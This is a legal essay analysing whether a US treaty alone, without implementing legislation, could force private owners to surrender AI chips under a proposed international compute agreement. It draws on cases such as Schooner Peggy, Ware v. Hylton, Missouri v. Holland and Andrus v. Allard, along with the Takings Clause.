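# Whether the US Treaty Power Alone Can Compel Private Parties to Surrender AI Hardware

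## What a chip agreement asks of owners and how a treaty becomes US law

A chip agreement is an international agreement that would require governments or private owners to declare, move, monitor, hand over or destroy AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI systems. Researchers have proposed such agreements to slow or stop the development of dangerous AI. Private companies own most of the chips, so any chip agreement the United States joined would raise the constitutional question of whether the treaty alone could make an American owner give up the hardware, or whether Congress would also have to pass a statute. A related question is whether the government would have to pay owners.

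Suppose the President signs a chip agreement with China, two-thirds of the senators present consent, the President ratifies it, and it enters into force, but Congress passes no statute to implement it. A federal official then comes to a data center in Virginia to take its owner's chips. That requires legal authority, and an order from the President is not enough. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress gave him the power. Without a statute, the official's authority would have to come from the treaty itself.

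Surrender, meaning an owner's forced loss of possession, could involve transferring chips to the government, moving them to a supervised site, or destroying them. A company whose chips are moved to a supervised site might still hold title to them, which could matter a good deal in determining what the government owes.

### What the proposals would do, and to whom

One detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft starts with the United States and China and works mainly through hardware, because so few companies control the supply. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.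 Governments would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips into monitored facilities. An international technical body would oversee the transfer, decommissioning and destruction of chips and track sales of new ones. If inspectors could not verify what the chips in a facility were doing, the facility would have to shut down. MIRI puts the price of a cluster at the threshold at roughly $500,000 in 2025 and compares it to what a well-funded university lab might have, so the duty would extend well beyond the largest technology companies. Other proposals are milder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty that would place developers above a computing threshold under oversight, which can be done without moving their chips.

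Still, a few large companies own most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, calculated in 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure includes chips in the companies' foreign data centers and leaves out some owners whom Epoch AI could not track, so the five companies' share of the chips on American soil could be higher or lower. All five are American, though, so any chip agreement that includes the United States would have to deal with them. Owners and users are often different companies. Epoch AI also noted that cloud companies rent out much of their capacity, that even Meta rents some of what it uses, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly interested in buying their own hardware. Taking a cloud company's chips would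 also interrupt its customers' work, but the owner has the most straightforward property claim.

No chip agreement was in force in early December 2026, and neither the US nor China had announced negotiations toward one. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported these as useful steps at a meeting without major breakthroughs. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not describe any treaty text for the Senate to vote on.

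Meanwhile, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Such export limits control who may buy or use a chip, but they do not take chips from American owners. Trump also told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The nearest thing to a treaty process was Singapore's September proposal for a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. But Singapore's foreign minister thought it was too late to ask for a pause and argued for institutions that could set safeguards and standards, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework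 convention on AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Three ways to make an international agreement

In international law, "treaty" means any binding agreement between countries. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that American lawyers normally use the word only for agreements that go through the Senate. These are called Article II treaties, after the article of the Constitution that creates the procedure. The President negotiates the treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the President then ratifies it. Two-thirds is 67 votes if all 100 senators are present. The House of Representatives does not vote. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, which the President must accept to ratify the treaty.

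A congressional-executive agreement instead goes through both houses by ordinary majorities, like a bill. Because the approval is an act of Congress, the same act could order owners to hand over their chips, name the agency that collects them and set aside money to pay for them. Officials collecting the chips would then be acting under a statute, which would remove most of the difficulty.

The President can also make a sole executive agreement, with no vote in either house. The Constitution does not provide for either kind of executive agreement, yet the United States makes most of its international commitments outside the Senate procedure. Mulligan notes that whether an executive agreement ranks with a federal statute depends on the nature of the agreement. A sole executive agreement is therefore a weaker legal basis for a seizure than an Article II treaty, which the Constitution expressly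 provides for.

### Supreme law, and law for whom

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land. The framers were responding to a failure under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which let Congress make treaties but left it to rely on the state legislatures to honor them. The peace treaty of 1783 promised British creditors that they could collect their prewar debts, and many of the legislatures deliberately flouted it, according to Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land*, an annotated text of the Treaty Clause. Virginia had let its citizens discharge debts to British subjects by paying the state treasury in depreciating paper money. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court enforced the treaty over the Virginia law.

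*Ware* is good evidence that a treaty can change what one private person owes another without a federal statute. It is less clear how far the case helps the official in Virginia, because the debtors in *Ware* already owed the money, and the treaty removed a state law that had excused them from paying. A data center owner would have no duty to hand over its chips before the treaty created one.

A treaty is primarily a set of promises between governments. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), the Supreme Court said that a treaty's enforcement depends on "the interest and the honor of the governments" that joined it. If the United States promised China that it would consolidate its large chip clusters and then failed to do so, China would have a grievance against the United States and could pursue it by negotiation or harsher means. That failure would not mean that a company in Virginia had broken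 any law. Some treaty provisions do apply directly to private people. An older authority quoted by Justia distinguishes provisions by who bears the obligation. Courts usually apply those that define the rights and duties of individuals, while promises to pay money, cede territory, or collect and supply information are addressed to public authorities. Justia's annotations acknowledge that the two kinds overlap at many points. They would overlap in a chip agreement, because a government could hardly keep a promise to consolidate chips without making somebody give them up.

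A treaty, or a single provision of one, is self-executing if American courts apply it as law without a statute. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States toward the other countries, but American courts will not enforce it until Congress passes implementing legislation. The modern test for telling the two apart comes from *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

### When a treaty and a statute conflict

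The Supremacy Clause puts treaties above state law but does not rank them against federal statutes. When a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, courts apply the last-in-time rule, under which the later one controls. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Treaties in the Federal Courts*, an essay from the federal courts' research agency, traces the rule to a dispute about hemp. Under an 1832 treaty, Russian goods were to face duties no higher than those on similar goods from elsewhere. Congress then set a lower tariff on raw hemp from India than on hemp from any other country, and importers of Russian hemp sued for the lower rate. In *Taylor v. Morton* (1855), Justice Benjamin Curtis, sitting in a lower court, ruled against them. He reasoned that if a treaty could block a later statute, Congress would need a foreign country's consent to legislate on matters within its own powers.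 The Supreme Court adopted the rule, and in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) it wrote that "the last one in date will control the other", provided that the treaty is self-executing.

Under the rule, a later treaty can override a statute just as a later statute can override a treaty, but in practice statutes have nearly always won. The one Supreme Court decision in which a later treaty displaced a federal statute is *Cook v. United States* (1933). The Coast Guard had seized a British ship carrying liquor under the Tariff Act of 1922, but a 1924 treaty barred seizures more than an hour's sailing from shore, and the Court applied the treaty. Even this precedent is odd, because Congress had reenacted the tariff provision in 1930, so going strictly by dates the statute should have won, as Justia observes. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the government's own lawyer had also asked the Court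 to rule for the treaty, because the Coast Guard had ignored Justice Department instructions to obey it. And the treaty in *Cook* reduced the government's power to seize private property, whereas a chip agreement would have to enlarge it, which would be harder to ask a court to accept on the basis of one case.

Courts also try to avoid finding a conflict. In *United States v. Lee Yen Tai* (1902), the Supreme Court required the words of a statute or treaty to show "clearly and distinctly" an intention to override an earlier law. So if an existing federal statute protected the data center owner's possession of the chips, vague treaty language about "consolidation" would probably not override it.

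The rule would also let a later Congress override any chip agreement in domestic law. If a new statute forbade officials to collect chips, American courts would follow it, and owners would keep their chips. The United States would then be in breach of its obligation to its treaty partners, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* points out, but that breach would be handled through diplomacy.

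### What the Fifth Amendment requires

The Constitution outranks both treaties and statutes, and the provision that matters most to an owner is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The clause lets the government take property for public use if it pays for it. An owner who relies on the clause ordinarily sues the United States under the Tucker Act and receives money rather than the property. Just compensation normally means the fair market value on the day of the taking. That date could matter a great deal for AI chips, because each new generation lowers the price of the last.

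In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a federal program requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking, for which the government owed just compensation. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the Takings Clause protects movable property as well as land. An owner of chips therefore has the same protection as a homeowner.

A treaty cannot appropriate the money to compensate chip owners. Article I of the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, and the House of Representatives has defended this requirement since 1796, when the Jay Treaty with Great Britain needed funds. Supporters of the treaty argued that it was already the law of the land and that the House was bound to pay. James Madison and Albert Gallatin answered that the House was free to decide. The House voted the money,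 together with a resolution by Madison asserting its right to deliberate on such questions, and Congress has followed that precedent on appropriations ever since, according to Justia. A President who wanted an orderly buyout, with the money ready when the chips were collected, would therefore need Congress to appropriate it, even if the treaty supplied everything else.

### Three questions for the courts

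The official's claim to the chips raises three questions, and different lines of cases deal with each. The first is whether the treaty power allows the President and Senate to make a treaty about privately owned computer hardware. The second is whether a valid treaty places a duty on the owner or only on the United States. The third is, if the treaty does bind the owner, which constitutional protections the owner keeps and whether those include compensation.

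These questions are easy to confuse. Advocates of a broad treaty power often cite *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which upheld the protection of migratory birds under a treaty with Great Britain. But Congress had passed a statute to carry out that treaty, so the case does not show what legal effect the treaty would have had alone. An owner who establishes that a chip treaty has no domestic force without a statute can keep the hardware, at least until Congress passes one, while an owner who wins only on compensation must surrender the hardware and file a claim for the money.

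## The Schooner Peggy: a treaty that took private property with no statute

The best precedent for taking private property by treaty alone is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. The Schooner Peggy* (1801). A lower court had awarded a captured French ship to the United States and the American sailors who took it. While the case was on appeal, the United States ratified a treaty that promised to return such ships. Chief Justice John Marshall ordered this one returned, although Congress had passed no statute to carry out the promise. An official who demanded AI hardware from a Virginia data center under a treaty alone would probably cite this case first.

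### A ship taken near Port-au-Prince

In the late 1790s the United States and France fought an undeclared naval war. French privateers, private ships licensed to attack trade, had been seizing American merchant vessels. Congress responded with *An Act further to protect the Commerce of the United States* (1798), which let the President order navy commanders to capture armed French ships on the high seas. A court then had to decide whether each capture was lawful. If it was, the court condemned the ship, which meant the French owners lost it and the captors shared in its value under rules set by Congress.

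In April 1800 the navy ship Trumbull ran the Peggy aground a few miles west of Port-au-Prince and took it to Connecticut. The Peggy was a French trading schooner carrying ten people, coffee and sugar, and four small cannon. It also carried dispatches for the French government from Toussaint Louverture, who controlled that coast and was on friendly terms with the United States.

The district judge ordered the ship returned to its owners because he thought its guns were only for self-defense and that a ship stuck on Toussaint's shore was not on the high seas. The government's attorney appealed on behalf of the United States and the Trumbull's crew. The district judge declined to sit on the appeal because his son was an officer on the Trumbull and stood to share in the money, so Justice William Cushing heard it alone. On September 23, 1800, Cushing reversed the decision, condemned the ship,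 and awarded half to the United States and half to the Trumbull's officers and men.

A week later, diplomats in Paris signed a convention, another name for a treaty, to settle the conflict. Its fourth article required each side to restore property "captured, and not yet definitively condemned". The Peggy's case went to the Supreme Court on a writ dated October 2, long before news of the signing could have crossed the Atlantic. Ratification took more than a year because the Senate rejected one article and France accepted the change only on a condition. The President proclaimed the convention on December 21, 1801, and the Supreme Court decided the case the same day.

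### What Marshall decided

The captors' lawyers argued first that Cushing had already condemned the ship "definitively", because the law called his decree a final sentence. Marshall replied that a final sentence ended the lower court's power over the case but did not settle who owned the ship if the losing side appealed. Courts hardly ever condemned ships except by a final sentence, so on the captors' reading "definitively" would have added nothing to the treaty.

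Their second argument was that an appeals court could ask only whether the lower court had been right when it ruled, and that a later treaty could not make a correct ruling wrong. Marshall answered that, under the Supremacy Clause, a treaty that affects the rights of people in a lawsuit "as much binds those rights" as an act of Congress does. If the law changes before the appeal is over, the court must apply the new law, even if that means setting aside a judgment that was "rightful when rendered".

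Marshall also conceded that returning a ship might, by itself, be an executive act, since carrying out a promise between nations is generally the executive's job. But here the captors were asking a court to condemn a ship that the law of the land required to be returned, and a court that agreed would itself be breaking that law. The decision therefore concerns what judges must do with a case already before them. It does not establish what an official may do to an owner, such as a chip owner, who is not in court.

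Marshall then turned to the crew's loss. He thought a court should try hard to avoid reading a new law in a way that upsets existing rights in an ordinary private dispute. But in "great national concerns", where the government sacrifices rights acquired in war, the court should follow the treaty's plain meaning. If the nation had "given up the vested rights of its citizens", the government, not the court, should consider whether to compensate them.

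Marshall may only have been describing who was in a position to pay, though one could take his words to mean that compensation was optional. The Court did not rule on a Fifth Amendment claim, because nobody in the case had asked for money and, as Marshall noted, nobody had questioned whether the treaty was constitutional. No court could have ordered the United States to pay the crew in 1801, because Congress did not create the Court of Claims, where people could bring money claims against the government, until 1855.

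The convention was enough to return a ship still under a court's control, but Congress had to pass a statute to pay for one that the government could not give back. In April 1802, *An Act making an appropriation for defraying the expenses which may arise* set aside up to $318,000 for French ships and property that the United States had to restore or pay for under the convention. The act did not mention the American crews.

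### The Virginians who had to pay twice

The Trumbull's crew lost an award that the Supreme Court might have overturned anyway. The debtors in *Ware v. Hylton*, the 1796 case about prewar British debts, also lost, though they had better reason to think their payment was final. Daniel Hylton's firm and Francis Eppes had signed a bond to a British partnership in 1774. In 1780 they paid $3,111 toward it into Virginia's loan office under the state's discharge law. Thomas Jefferson, then the governor, signed their receipt. After the war, the surviving British partner sued them for the money.

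The case affected many other people, because Virginians owed British creditors more than $2 million from before the war, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ware v. Hylton 3 Dallas 199 (1796)*. John Marshall, who wrote the Peggy opinion five years later, was one of the debtors' lawyers. He argued that a treaty could not annul a law that Virginia had passed as a sovereign state, and lost.

An article of the peace treaty provided that creditors would meet with "no lawful impediment" to recovering their debts in sterling. The debtors argued that this only obliged Virginia to repeal its law, and that the law remained a good defense until Virginia did so. This was an early version of the argument that a treaty is non-self-executing. Justice Samuel Chase rejected it because the article's wording did not call for any action by a legislature. A debtor could raise a legal impediment only in court,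 so Chase read the article as an instruction to judges not to accept one. He agreed that other treaty provisions might need a legislature or the executive to carry them out.

In *Ware v. Hylton*, Chase had no doubt that the government could give up private rights in this way. He pointed out that the states had often taken land for forts and roads, and had "uniformly compensated the proprietors". In his view, a treaty that sacrificed private property to obtain peace was not void for that reason. The debtors' side argued that the debtors should at least get their money back, and Chase agreed. He wrote that "ample compensation ought to be made" to everyone the treaty had injured, and quoted the Takings Clause in support.

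Chase did not order anyone to pay the compensation. He thought Virginia had been entitled to the money and did not have to return it, and the United States was not a party to the lawsuit, which was between a creditor and his debtors. He expected whoever had the duty to compensate the debtors to do so. The justices wrote separate opinions, so his statement about compensation is one judge's view and not a holding of the Court. It is still good evidence that, a few years after the Fifth Amendment took effect, a Supreme Court justice thought the amendment applied to losses caused by a treaty and would enforce the treaty before anyone had been paid.

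### The merchants' long wait

The convention that returned the Peggy to its French owners also ended the claims against France of a much larger group of Americans, the merchants whose ships and cargoes the French had seized during the 1790s. The United States had pressed France to pay them, while France complained that the United States had broken the 1778 treaties that brought France into the Revolutionary War on the American side. The convention's second article postponed both disputes, but the Senate struck it out. Napoleon accepted the change on condition that each country give up the claims the article had covered. The United States therefore gave up the merchants' claims in exchange for release from its obligations under the old treaties.

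The merchants and their heirs asked Congress for the money for most of the nineteenth century. Congress passed two bills to help them, but Presidents Polk and Pierce each vetoed one. A third became law as *An act to provide for the ascertainment of claims of American citizens* (1885). It sent the claims to the Court of Claims but made the court's findings "merely advisory" and did not commit the United States to pay anything.

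The court issued its main opinion a year later, in *Gray v. United States* (1886). Judge Davis concluded that the bargain with France fell within the meaning of the Takings Clause. He conceded that the claims were not property in every legal sense, since they were worth something only if the government chose to press them. But the government had promised to press them, their value could be calculated in money, and the country had spent that value on a public purpose. He thought the government could make such a trade, but that a citizen whose property it gave up had a right to be paid, even if no court could enforce that right.

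Davis also had secondhand evidence of Marshall's view. According to an 1846 speech by Senator Clayton, Marshall had said that the government was under "the strongest obligation" to compensate the merchants. Marshall's statement was not about the Trumbull's crew, but it counts against reading his remark in the Peggy case to mean that the government owed nothing.

*Gray* has limited authority because it was advice to Congress, and a later Supreme Court decision weakens it further. When Congress first appropriated money for the claims, in 1891, it directed that awards go to the original victims' next of kin, even where a victim had gone bankrupt and creditors might have expected the money. Heirs then disputed who qualified, and in *Blagge v. Balch* (1896) the Court held that Congress had meant the payments as "gratuity and grace, and not as of right". That holding is hard to reconcile with a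 constitutional debt, which one would expect to pass to creditors or under a will like any other asset. The Court was interpreting the 1891 law, though, and did not have to decide whether the Fifth Amendment would have required payment without it.

Congress paid the claims slowly. Vandereedt (1991), in *Do We Have Any Records Relating to French Spoliation Claims?*, a guide to the National Archives files, counted 5,520 petitioners under the 1885 act. She found at least four appropriations between 1891 and 1905, and many claims still unsettled in 1924. A newspaper report, *French Spoliation Cases Are Ended*, put the total appropriated at almost $4 million when lawyers argued the last cases, with about $1 million still to pay. In 1935 the Senate was considering another bill for the unpaid awards, which Logan (1935) reported on for the Claims Committee in *French spoliations, report to accompany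 S. 916*. As late as 1954, Chief Judge Jones of the Court of Claims wrote an opinion in a suit over one of the claims.

A chip owner would start from a better position than the merchants, who had only a hope of collecting from France. Chips are plainly property, and their owner already possesses them. Congress also passed the Tucker Act in 1887, so an owner would not need a special law just to sue for compensation. Whether an owner could use that route after a treaty is a separate question, which the Court of Claims faced in *Seery v. United States* (1955). Even so, the merchants' experience gives owners a reason to want Congress to appropriate the money before anyone collects the hardware.

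### How close is this to taking chips?

The crew's right to the Peggy was not yet final, and Congress had created it. A note printed with the 1798 act describes the right of capture as "entirely derived from the law", and without that law the sailors would have had no share to lose. A cloud company, by contrast, has bought its chips and owns them outright. Marshall's reading of the convention also suggests that a crew would have kept its award if the French owners had accepted the condemnation instead of appealing. The treaty he enforced left some settled ownership alone, whereas a chip agreement would have to override settled ownership.

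I would not rest the whole distinction on finality, however.

Marshall called what the crew had lost "vested rights", and the Virginia debtors had held their receipt for sixteen years when the Supreme Court made it worthless. So an owner cannot defeat a treaty merely by showing that they already owned the property. A stronger argument is that the debtors, unlike a chip owner, had taken on the obligation themselves.

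The form of the case matters more. The Peggy was a particular ship, already in port. Judges had to award it to one side or the other, and the convention determined which. With chips, there would be no lawsuit under way when the treaty took effect. The government could start one by asking a court to order a company to give up its hardware, and the company would then be a party whose rights the treaty might bind. But the judge would need a rule from the treaty that specified which chips the company must give up, to whom, and by when. A promise that each government will consolidate its large clusters does not specify these things. In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), the forerunner of *Medellín*, Marshall later limited the kind of treaty that courts can apply directly.

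No official had to search for the Peggy or seize it under the treaty, because the navy had already captured it under the 1798 act. The treaty only undid the result. In *Ware*, too, the treaty removed a defense in a private lawsuit and gave no official any new power. Collecting chips, by contrast, would require officials to find them, enter private buildings, and deal with uncooperative owners. When the government wanted to seize French ships, Congress passed a statute that said who could take them and what would happen to them afterward. Neither case suggests that a treaty could have replaced that statute.

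The ship also went back to the people who had owned it before the navy took it, and the United States gave up its own half of the award along with the crew's. Under a chip agreement, the government would instead be taking property from its original owner. The Peggy is therefore a much weaker precedent for surrender than its result first suggests.

The Peggy still rules out an owner's argument that only Congress can change private property rights. Suppose a chip agreement listed chips by serial number and transferred title to the United States on a fixed date. If a dispute over those chips were already in court on that date, the Peggy would be good authority for a judge to apply the treaty as written, even before the owner had received any money. It would be much weaker authority for an official to enter a data center without the owner's consent.

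## Missouri v. Holland: what subjects a treaty may cover

The Peggy case shows that a treaty can change private rights without a statute, at least for property already before a court. It does not settle whether the President and Senate may make a treaty about computer hardware. The main authority on that question is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the migratory bird case, which makes it fairly easy to defend AI chips as a subject for a treaty.

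### From a bird statute to a bird treaty

States had little reason to restrict the hunting of migratory birds, since the benefit would mostly have gone to hunters elsewhere. Congress protected the birds by federal law in 1913, although even the bill's supporters doubted that the Constitution allowed it. In *Treaty-Making and the Nation*, a history of the treaty power, Golove (2000) traces the doubt to earlier decisions in which the Supreme Court had ruled that each state held the wild game within its borders in trust for its people. Two federal district courts, in Arkansas and Kansas, soon struck down the act.

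Just after the Senate voted for the 1913 act, Senator Elihu Root of New York, a former Secretary of State, had offered a resolution calling for a bird treaty with Canada. He thought such a treaty might give the government "constitutional authority to deal with this subject". Britain still handled Canada's foreign relations, so the United States signed the treaty with Britain, on August 16, 1916. The Senate consented thirteen days later, after half an hour of debate.

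Congress then passed the *Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (1918) to carry out the treaty. The House approved it 236 to 49. The government had appealed the Arkansas ruling to the Supreme Court but, as Golove recounts, expected to lose. It therefore delayed the argument and dropped the appeal once the new act was in place. The Arkansas judge who had struck down the 1913 act upheld the 1918 one.

Missouri sued Ray Holland, a federal game warden, to stop him from enforcing the act in the state. It lost in the district court and again in the Supreme Court, by seven votes to two. The two dissenters wrote no opinion.

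### How Holmes reached the result

Missouri relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the United States. The state argued that if Congress could not protect the birds by statute, a treaty could not do it either. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected that test. The Constitution expressly gives the national government the power to make treaties, so the Tenth Amendment does not reserve it to the states. The Constitution also lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate but does not list the subjects of treaties. Holmes thought an act of Congress might be unable to deal with some urgent national matters that "a treaty followed by such an act" could.

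Justice Holmes was also unwilling to assume that nobody in the country had the power to act. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties. As Golove explains the argument, if the national government could not make a treaty about birds, nobody could. The same would be true of chips, since Virginia could not negotiate a treaty with China over data centers in Virginia.

Holmes's second step, which he stated in one sentence, was that if the treaty was valid, so was the statute, because Congress may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers. Rosenkranz (2014) and other critics challenged this step in connection with *Bond v. United States* (2014), arguing that a treaty cannot increase Congress's legislative power.

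Holmes wrote, in a sentence that has alarmed people ever since, that it was "open to question" whether a treaty needed more than the correct formal procedure to count as made under the authority of the United States. Read alone, that sentence would make any properly ratified treaty valid. But Holmes immediately denied that the treaty power was unlimited. He also noted that the bird treaty did not violate any "prohibitory words" in the Constitution, a remark that four justices in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) later cited when they concluded that treaties must respect constitutional rights. The Takings Clause is a prohibition of that kind, so *Holland* is poor support for a claim that a treaty could cancel a chip owner's right to compensation.

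### What the treaty left to Congress

Parts of the *Convention between the United States and Great Britain* (1916) read like rules for private people. The convention set a closed season for most game birds from March 10 to September 1, "during which no hunting shall be done" except under permits for science or breeding. It also required anyone sending a package of birds across the Canadian border to mark it with the shipper's name and address and an accurate statement of the contents.

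But the same treaty left much to later lawmaking. Each government was to limit its hunting season to no more than three and a half months, on dates that it would "define by law or regulation". In Article VIII, the two governments agreed to take, or propose to their legislatures, "the necessary measures" for carrying out the treaty. Kansas, which supported Missouri in the Supreme Court, pointed out that the federal regulations in force in the two states closed the season on December 31, while the treaty's own closed season began on March 10. For about ten weeks each winter, the federal ban on hunting game birds therefore came from the statute and its regulations, not from the treaty's fixed dates.

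Congress passed the 1918 act almost nineteen months after the treaty took effect. The act supplied nearly everything a game warden needed to enforce it. It made it unlawful to hunt, possess, ship or sell the birds unless federal regulations allowed it. Federal employees could arrest people they saw breaking the law, search any place if they had a warrant, and seize birds. A court could then order the birds forfeited to the United States and fine the offender up to $500, imprison them for up to six months, or both. The act also provided money for enforcement.

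Maryland wanted to kill mute swans, a European species that was eating and disrupting the underwater plants of the Chesapeake Bay. The 1916 treaty covers swans, but in 2004 Congress limited the statute to native species. In *Fund for Animals, Inc. v. Dirk Kempthorne* (2006), the D.C. Circuit followed the statute and rejected a challenge to the swans' loss of protection. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote separately that the bird treaties "plainly are non-self-executing", citing Article VIII and the lack of a private right to sue. Neither of the other two judges joined him, and the court did not need to decide the question. Still, his reading fits the text well, and it suggests that precise wording, like the rule about packages, may not be enough to make a provision self-executing if the treaty elsewhere calls for the governments to seek legislation.

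The migratory bird treaties still bind the United States internationally even if Congress changes domestic law. The Congressional Research Service (2025) warned that bills to let Alaska Natives sell more handicrafts containing bird parts might conflict with those treaties.

*Holland* is therefore a case about a treaty plus a statute. Holmes did not think every treaty needed a statute, since he said that a treaty may override a state's control over private relations and cited *Ware v. Hylton*, which involved no federal statute. But he had no reason to ask what Holland could have done to a hunter under the treaty alone. If a chip agreement copied Article VIII, the official at the Virginia data center would probably have to wait for Congress to pass a statute. Judging by the 1918 act, that statute would likely impose a duty on owners, grant a power to search, set rules for seizure, and provide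 a budget.

### Missouri's claim to own the birds

Missouri also argued that it owned the wild birds within its borders, as its statutes declared. Holmes called this "a slender reed". He wrote that nobody possessed wild birds and that "possession is the beginning of ownership". The birds had not been in Missouri the day before and might be a thousand miles away in a week.

Justice Holmes could not have said of a cloud company's chips, as he did of wild birds, that no one possesses them. The company bought the chips, keeps them in a locked building, and can identify each one, so its claim to own them is much stronger than Missouri's claim to the migratory birds.

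A treaty may still cover chips. Holmes listed earlier cases in which treaties had overridden state law on debts and the inheritance of land, both of which are ordinary private property. The company's better title to its chips helps it mainly in arguing that the government must pay for them, an issue *Holland* did not reach. Missouri sued to stop a game warden from doing his job, and no one asked to be paid for birds the government had taken.

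### Are chips a proper subject for a treaty?

Golove reads Holmes as keeping an older rule that a treaty must concern a subject proper for negotiation between nations. The strictness of that rule has been disputed for a century. In 1929 Charles Evans Hughes, a former Secretary of State who became Chief Justice the next year, suggested that treaties might have to deal with "matters of international concern" and might not reach matters normally left to the states. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law, an influential summary by legal scholars and practitioners, rejected any such requirement.

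Justice Clarence Thomas revived the stricter view in his separate opinion in *Bond*. He wrote that the treaty power can be used to "arrange intercourse with other nations, but not ..." (quoted in *Bond Court's Institutional Truce*), though he acknowledged that the line might not always be obvious. According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* (Dodge 2014), only three justices would have had courts enforce such limits, while the majority avoided the issue.

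A chip agreement with China would probably pass even Thomas's test. Holmes upheld the bird treaty because it served "a national interest of very nearly the first magnitude" that the United States could protect only by acting with another country. That interest was in preserving a food supply and the birds that protected forests and crops from insects. A President who presented a chip agreement as protection against a catastrophe caused by AI would be claiming a larger interest, and courts rarely question such claims in foreign affairs.

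The need for a partner is also stronger for AI hardware than it was for birds. The legal historian G. Edward White objected that the United States could have protected its birds without Canada's help by banning the killing. Golove replied that each country had good reason to bind itself only if the other did too, since otherwise one could take advantage of the other's restraint. Likewise, if American companies gave up their AI chips while Chinese companies kept theirs, the United States would bear the burden of the policy and might get little safety in return.

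An owner's best argument is that chips in a Virginia data center, unlike migrating birds, may stay where they are until they wear out. The government's lawyers in *Holland* told the Court that it did not have to decide whether a treaty could protect game that never left the United States, and Holmes relied on the fact that the birds were only passing through Missouri. But treaties have long governed who may inherit land, which does not cross borders either. Kansas had also told the Court that the ducks and geese hunted in the state bred in the United States and did not migrate to Canada. Holmes did not discuss the point, which suggests that a treaty can cover a whole class of things without proof that each one crosses the border.

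The argument might be stronger for small owners. A university whose cluster barely exceeded the threshold in MIRI's draft could call the cluster a purely domestic matter. The government would answer that a rule that exempted small clusters would be easy to evade by splitting up large ones, and that China would be accepting the same threshold.

Owners might also argue that the treaty is a pretext, but *Holland* makes this difficult. Golove, who defends the decision, concedes that if the government could ever be accused of making a treaty in bad faith, it was in *Holland*, because Root wanted to get around a limit on Congress. Yet the Court did not consider whether the treaty was made in bad faith.

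A chip agreement would depend less on *Holland* than the bird treaty did. Since 1920 the Supreme Court has come to read Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce much more broadly, and in 1979 it called the old assumption that this power did not reach migratory wildlife "clearly flawed". The power much more clearly covers chips that companies buy from foreign factories and rent to customers across the country. Missouri's states' rights objection therefore has little force here, even if later courts narrow or overturn Holmes's rule about statutes.

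Part of Holmes's argument does not apply to chips. He feared that a power every civilized government needs might exist nowhere in the United States, but Congress plainly has that power over chips. A court would therefore have less reason to stretch a treaty into a substitute for a statute Congress could pass at any time.

### Feathers people already owned

A later dispute over the bird laws involved property that people did possess. The Interior Department had banned the sale of feathers and other parts of protected birds, including birds that hunters had killed lawfully before the protection began. After the government prosecuted two dealers for selling Native American artifacts made partly of old feathers, dealers in these artifacts sued. They argued that the ban took their property without compensation, and a three-judge court in Colorado ruled for them.

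In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Brennan explained that ownership is a "bundle" of rights and that destroying one "strand" is not a taking if the owner keeps the rest. The dealers could no longer sell the artifacts, which was their most profitable use, but they could still keep and transport them. Brennan stressed that the regulations "do not compel the surrender of the artifacts" and that there was "no physical invasion or restraint upon them". He also accepted the reason for banning all sales, which was that no one can reliably tell an old feather from a new one, so an exception for old feathers would have let poachers pass off new ones as old.

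A chip agreement that controlled only sales or certain uses would closely resemble the feather ban. It might bar owners from selling chips to unapproved buyers or from running the largest training jobs. A cloud company would lose money, perhaps a lot, but it would keep the hardware and could rent it out for all other uses. Under *Allard*, the government would have a good argument that it owed no compensation.

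That argument would weaken as the restrictions grew, because the Court considers all of an owner's property rights together. Someone who cannot sell a feathered headdress can still keep and use it, but a chip that its owner may not run, rent or sell is nearly worthless. Under the shutdown rule in MIRI's draft, a closure of a few days might pass as regulation, but a permanent one would be much harder for the government to defend, even though the chips would stay where they were.

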